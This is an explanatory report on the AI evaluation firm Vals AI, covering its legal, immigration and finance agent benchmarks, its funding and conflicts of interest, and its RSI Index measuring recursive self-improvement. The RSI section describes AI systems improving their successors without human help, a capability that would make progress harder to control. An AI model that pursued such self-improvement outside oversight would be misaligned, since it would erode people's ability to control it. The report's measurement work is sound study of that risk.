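Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests models as agents that can search case law and the web over many steps. Every model scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required it to reconcile authorities from different courts, jurisdictions or bodies of law. In the October 2025 study, average scores were also 14 points lower on the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's scores did not fall. The later benchmark's results make it much less likely that the earlier gap was due to chance in a small sample.

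The other two tests dealt with people who may have no lawyer. In November 2026 Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published results for 23 models on simulated conversations about civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the models met 78 to 87 per cent of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30 to 50 per cent of those for directing people to a specific local service. The best overall score was 76.4 per cent, below the 80 per cent that Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact. These results support Krishnan's hopes about access to justice less than the 2025 studies seemed to.

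Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, from October 2026, is more critical still. It has 262 questions written by experts, and Vals AI concluded that no model was good enough to be trusted with immigration guidance. Without web search, the models met 7.3 per cent of the criteria on policy from 2025 and 2026, compared with 64 per cent for established law. The best model with web search met 43.1 per cent of the criteria on recent policy.

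The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4 per cent of the criteria on average but gave a fully correct answer to only 26.3 per cent of the questions. The headline scores in 2025 were also averages that included partial credit, so a research product that scored 78 per cent may have answered far fewer than 78 per cent of the questions fully correctly.

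## From industry tests to a $400 million company, 2025 to 2026

In finance, Vals AI had already moved from question-answering to agents in 2025. In its launch tests, models mostly answered questions about text they were given, whereas an agent has to find the text itself, as a junior analyst does. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) described the company's test for finance agents in August 2025. Krishnan is the second author, Nashold is also an author, and Vals AI funded the work.

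### The Finance Agent Benchmark

Vals AI recruited specialists with at least two to three years' experience at large investment banks such as Goldman Sachs. The specialists wrote 537 questions in nine categories, and a second specialist checked each one. The questions ranged in difficulty from finding Salesforce's revenue in one quarter to working out how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a limit on its borrowing. The specialists focused on documents from 2024 onwards, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

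Each model had four tools: Google search, a search of the EDGAR filings database, one that saved the text of a web page, and one that fed saved text back to the model. None was a calculator or spreadsheet, although the paper mentions calculators in passing.

Another language model graded the responses. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o first broke the specialist's answer into separate checks, which the researchers reviewed by hand. One question asked how gross profit per car at Carvana, a used-car dealer, had changed between 2019 and 2024. Five checks covered the starting figure ($2,852), the final figure ($7,196), the annual growth rate (20.3 per cent) and two reasons for the increase. A further check was for anything that contradicted the specialist's answer. A response had to pass every check to count as correct, so one with all three numbers but only one reason would fail.

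OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8 per cent, at an average cost of $3.79 per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 45.9 per cent at $1.02 per question. The gap is well within the standard error of 2.2 points, so a bank had little reason to pay nearly four times as much for o3. These headline scores give each category equal weight so that the many easy look-up questions do not dominate. When every question counts equally, Claude leads with 52.0 per cent to o3's 51.4.

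Some of the weaker models could barely use the tools. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two tool calls per question and tried to extract facts from documents that did not exist. GPT-4o Mini made about 25, often repeating a search that had already failed.

The specialists took 16.8 minutes per question, at an estimated cost of $25.66, while o3 took about three minutes. These figures exclude the time needed to review an answer, which matters a lot when about half the answers are wrong. Bigeard and colleagues also wrote of a substantial gap between AI and human experts, but they did not measure one. The specialists' answers were the answer key, so the specialists have no accuracy score.

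Models have improved since those scores. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* expanded the test to 927 questions. In its earlier results, no model passed 58 per cent with partial credit, or 46 per cent when only perfect answers counted. By 6 October 2026, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led 73 models with 65.4 per cent. That score is not directly comparable with o3's 46.8 per cent, because the questions have changed and the newer figure almost certainly includes partial credit.

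The 2025 Finance Agent test also left out forecasting, an important part of an analyst's job. *Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 86 investment-research assignments, includes it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1 out of 100 overall but only 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. Most failures came from poor assumptions and accounting judgements, and few from retrieval or arithmetic. More than half of the Finance Agent questions tested simple retrieval or calculation, so even a very high score on that test would be weak evidence that a model could do an analyst's whole job.

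### How Vals AI tests models now

Vals AI still scores models on hidden questions, and it provides statistical evidence that scores on the set it licenses to companies are a good predictor of scores on the hidden questions. For Finance Agent, Bigeard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the 200 public and licensed questions and their scores on the 337 hidden ones.

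The company runs the models itself, usually with the same tools and settings for each. It grades answers automatically, using strict checks for questions with one right answer and a language model with a marking guide for the rest. According to Li and colleagues, this lets it produce results within hours of getting access to a new model. They also write that Vals AI limits the number of runs on its private tests. This is sensible because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, and repeated scores would help the developer work out how to score higher.

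When Vals AI runs a test once, the standard error it reports reflects the choice of questions, but when it runs a test three times, the error reflects only how much the score varied between runs. If a model scored 59, 60 and 61 per cent on the same 200 questions, the reported standard error would be about 0.6 points, although the error from the choice of questions could be as much as 3.5 points. A model with a small error bar on a repeated test could therefore still lose its lead on a new set of questions.

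Vals AI replaces tests that no longer separate the leading models. In May 2026 it replaced CorpFin, the credit-agreement test from the company's launch, with an Excel modelling benchmark. Even CorpFin's second version, described in Vals AI's *New Finance Agent Benchmark Released*, gave the model the text and asked a question about it. Spreadsheet modelling is closer to the work an analyst hands to a client. But because the test has changed, a buyer cannot use the new scores to see how much models have improved since 2024.

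### The Series A

On 13 August 2026, Vals AI announced a $40 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round, at a valuation of $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and 8VC and Bloomberg Beta invested again. The new investors were NextLadder Ventures, which later worked with Vals AI on its test of civil legal advice, and HRT Ventures. HRT is Hudson River Trading, one of Nashold's former employers.

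Pear VC, which had backed the company before its launch, probably also took part in the round. WSGR, the law firm that advised Vals AI on the deal, named it among the existing investors who did. Krishnan left it out of his announcement, but he may have named only some of the investors. WSGR also referred readers to coverage of the round in The New York Times.

Krishnan wrote that revenue had grown to eight times the 2025 total, the number of customers had doubled, and the team had tripled in six months. These are the company's own figures, and it published no totals, so they don't show how large its revenue was. If the customer and revenue figures cover similar periods, the average customer was paying about four times as much. Vals AI may have won a few very large contracts, which would make it more dependent on those customers.

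Vals AI has continued to add tests since the round. In late September it published a comparison of software that detects AI-written text, based on 494 private writing samples. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's general-purpose model, came first with a balanced accuracy of 98.4 per cent. In October the company moved further from testing by using Claude agents to search for new magnetic materials. The agents designed one promising compound, but their follow-up calculations suggested it might be hard to make.

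### Krishnan's case for independent measurement

In the essay announcing the round, Krishnan argued that AI has advanced through "hill-climbing", in which researchers set a measurable goal, find where a model falls short and improve it. He said models now reach these goals faster than people can set new ones. He also repeated two of the founders' points from 2024, that test questions leak and that developers test their own models. He concluded that AI had become a trillion-dollar market without the independent measurement that finance and healthcare have.

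The first part of the argument is well supported. Vals AI had to retire CorpFin and rewrite Finance Agent within about two years of its launch. Others describe a similar problem. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

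There is also good evidence that developers control how the public sees their scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts, where they highlight benchmarks they have chosen. Krishnan pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals AI's results in their model cards, the documents in which developers report a model's abilities and limits. This is a sign of acceptance, but developers still decide which outside scores to include, so independent testing only partly solves the problem of selective reporting. Vals AI's own leaderboards are a better guide because they also show the scores that a developer would prefer to leave out.

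It is harder to show that these problems create a need for independent evaluators. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, argued the opposite, that testing AI in-house gives a company an advantage over its competitors. This is persuasive for a company that does unusual work, since a public benchmark may have little to do with that work. It is less helpful to a small firm that cannot afford to build tests, or to anyone outside a developer who needs to check its claims.

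Vals AI sells custom tests, so it has partly accepted the case for them. Its product Vals Smith turns past changes to a company's code into tasks with hidden tests. The company can then see which model does best on its own software.

### Who pays, and what protects the scores

Vals AI is, as 8VC put it, a party "with no model to sell", but some of its customers do sell models. Sacra reports that businesses and AI developers negotiate individual contracts with the company, paying for access to its platform and for the amount of testing they do. The public leaderboards mainly build trust and attract those customers. Neither Sacra nor Vals AI gives the share of revenue that comes from AI developers, the figure outsiders most need to judge the conflict of interest.

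Vals AI might go easy on a developer that pays it, but licensing question sets also creates a less obvious problem. A developer that licenses a set gets private questions that Vals AI has shown to track the hidden test very closely. Even without training on them, the developer could use them to choose which version of a model to release. Competitors without a licence would not have that option.

Vals AI's published safeguards include hidden test sets, common settings, standard errors and open-source testing tools. These protect the scores from developers' influence better than from Vals AI's own interests. Its published method contains no conflict-of-interest policy, list of paying developers or ban on training with licensed questions. However, the company's 2025 report on legal research disclosed that at least one participant was a customer.

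A similar question arose with the Vals Web Search Index, which the company launched in October 2026 to compare search tools for AI agents. Four search providers, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, are partners in the index and are also ranked by it. Vals AI changes only the search tool and keeps the model and settings the same, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. The partners may have only provided access, but readers need to know whether they paid or helped design the test.

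The investors have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, one of the developers that Vals AI ranks. It had also backed a rival evaluator, LMArena, which grew out of the LMSYS voting leaderboard. Midha (2025), in *Investing in LMArena*, justified that investment on much the same grounds, that businesses would not rely on systems "evaluated by their own creators". The published scores show no obvious favouritism. On 6 October, Mistral ranked 14th of 17 developers when compared by their best models on the Vals Index, which combines Vals AI's tests into one score. This is weak evidence, though, because a subtle bias would be hard to see in a ranking.

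Li and colleagues, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, compared Vals AI to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P, and 8VC made a similar comparison. Rating agencies help investors who cannot check every borrower themselves. But the borrowers usually pay for the ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. The official US inquiry found that the agencies' failures were essential to the crisis. The comparison therefore suggests that markets want an independent evaluator, but it gives less reason to think that an evaluator paid by the companies it scores will stay independent.

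An analyst can adjust a credit rating to please a client. Vals AI would find it harder to favour one customer without changing everyone's results, because every model gets the same questions and marking rules. But the company still chooses those questions and rules, the weight of each test and when to retire it. If it published a list of the developers that pay it and a policy on conflicts of interest, the conflict would remain, but readers could take it into account when judging the scores.

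### Tests of AI risk

Krishnan also introduced tests of risks from advanced AI in the August announcement. The most developed is the RSI Index, which Vals AI built with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better successors without human help. This could make AI progress much faster and harder to control.

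Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) gives each model four research tasks with a fixed budget of time and computing power. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 matches a reference result, and 1 is the theoretical best. The index is the average of the four scores. The table shows the raw results behind them:

| Task | Start | Reference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte) | 2.92 | 1.24 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1.25 |
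| Train a small language model (bits per byte) | 1.37 | 0.85 | Claude Fable 5.2, 0.82 |
| Improve an automatic judge of apps (agreement with people) | 50% | 93.6% | GPT-6 Sol, 81.5% |
| Improve a model at Finance Agent v2 (score) | 35.4% | 59.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 44.5% |

Lower scores are better on the first two tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, compressed the 100 megabytes to just under 16, or 1.25 bits per byte. On the second task, it beat the reference, a published human result from 2019.

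The models were much weaker on the other two tasks. Twenty of the 27 failed to improve the finance model, and some made it far worse. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, rejected both when they failed its checks, and submitted the original model with better instructions. This raised the score from 35.4 to 40.0 per cent, so the task partly measures judgement about when not to retrain a model.

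Fable 5.2 has the highest average across the four tasks, at about 0.38, with Claude Opus 5.5 just behind. That is impressive for work done without human help, but below the reference level of 0.5. The index is only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because the models work on compression software and on smaller or cheaper models, not on their own successors.

In the results table, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have identical results and costs, to the dollar, on both the compression and the training task. Two separate runs would almost never match this closely, so Vals AI probably entered one model's results twice. The mistake would not affect the leaders, but the lower rankings are less certain.

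Models look less capable on a rival test of the same abilities. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) published results from Scale AI on 45 research tasks, measuring how much of the gap between a starting score and a perfect one each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 per cent, and Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 per cent. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent.

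By the same measure, Fable 5.2 closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score of zero on Vals AI's training task. The most likely explanation is that Vals AI's starting program was much easier to improve. Scale's broader set of tasks is probably a better guide to general research ability. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived.

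Krishnan gave much less detail about the other risk tests. He announced a cybersecurity benchmark built with unnamed "leading academics" but gave no scores. The benchmark is probably CyberBench, which Sacra lists among the company's tests. He described the mental-health work as initial.

### Work with government

In the same essay, Krishnan wrote that Vals AI had "supported the Department of Commerce and members of Congress working on AI policy". He did not say what the support was, who received it or whether the government paid for it. The support could have been anything from a briefing to a contract, so the statement is weak evidence that the company influenced policy.

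With Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures, Vals AI built Public Benefits Bench, which tests whether models correctly answer questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. According to Sacra, the benchmark has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, and experts have validated its marking guides. Sacra suggests that Vals AI could cover unemployment insurance and veterans' benefits next, and that public agencies could remain customers for longer than start-ups or AI developers.
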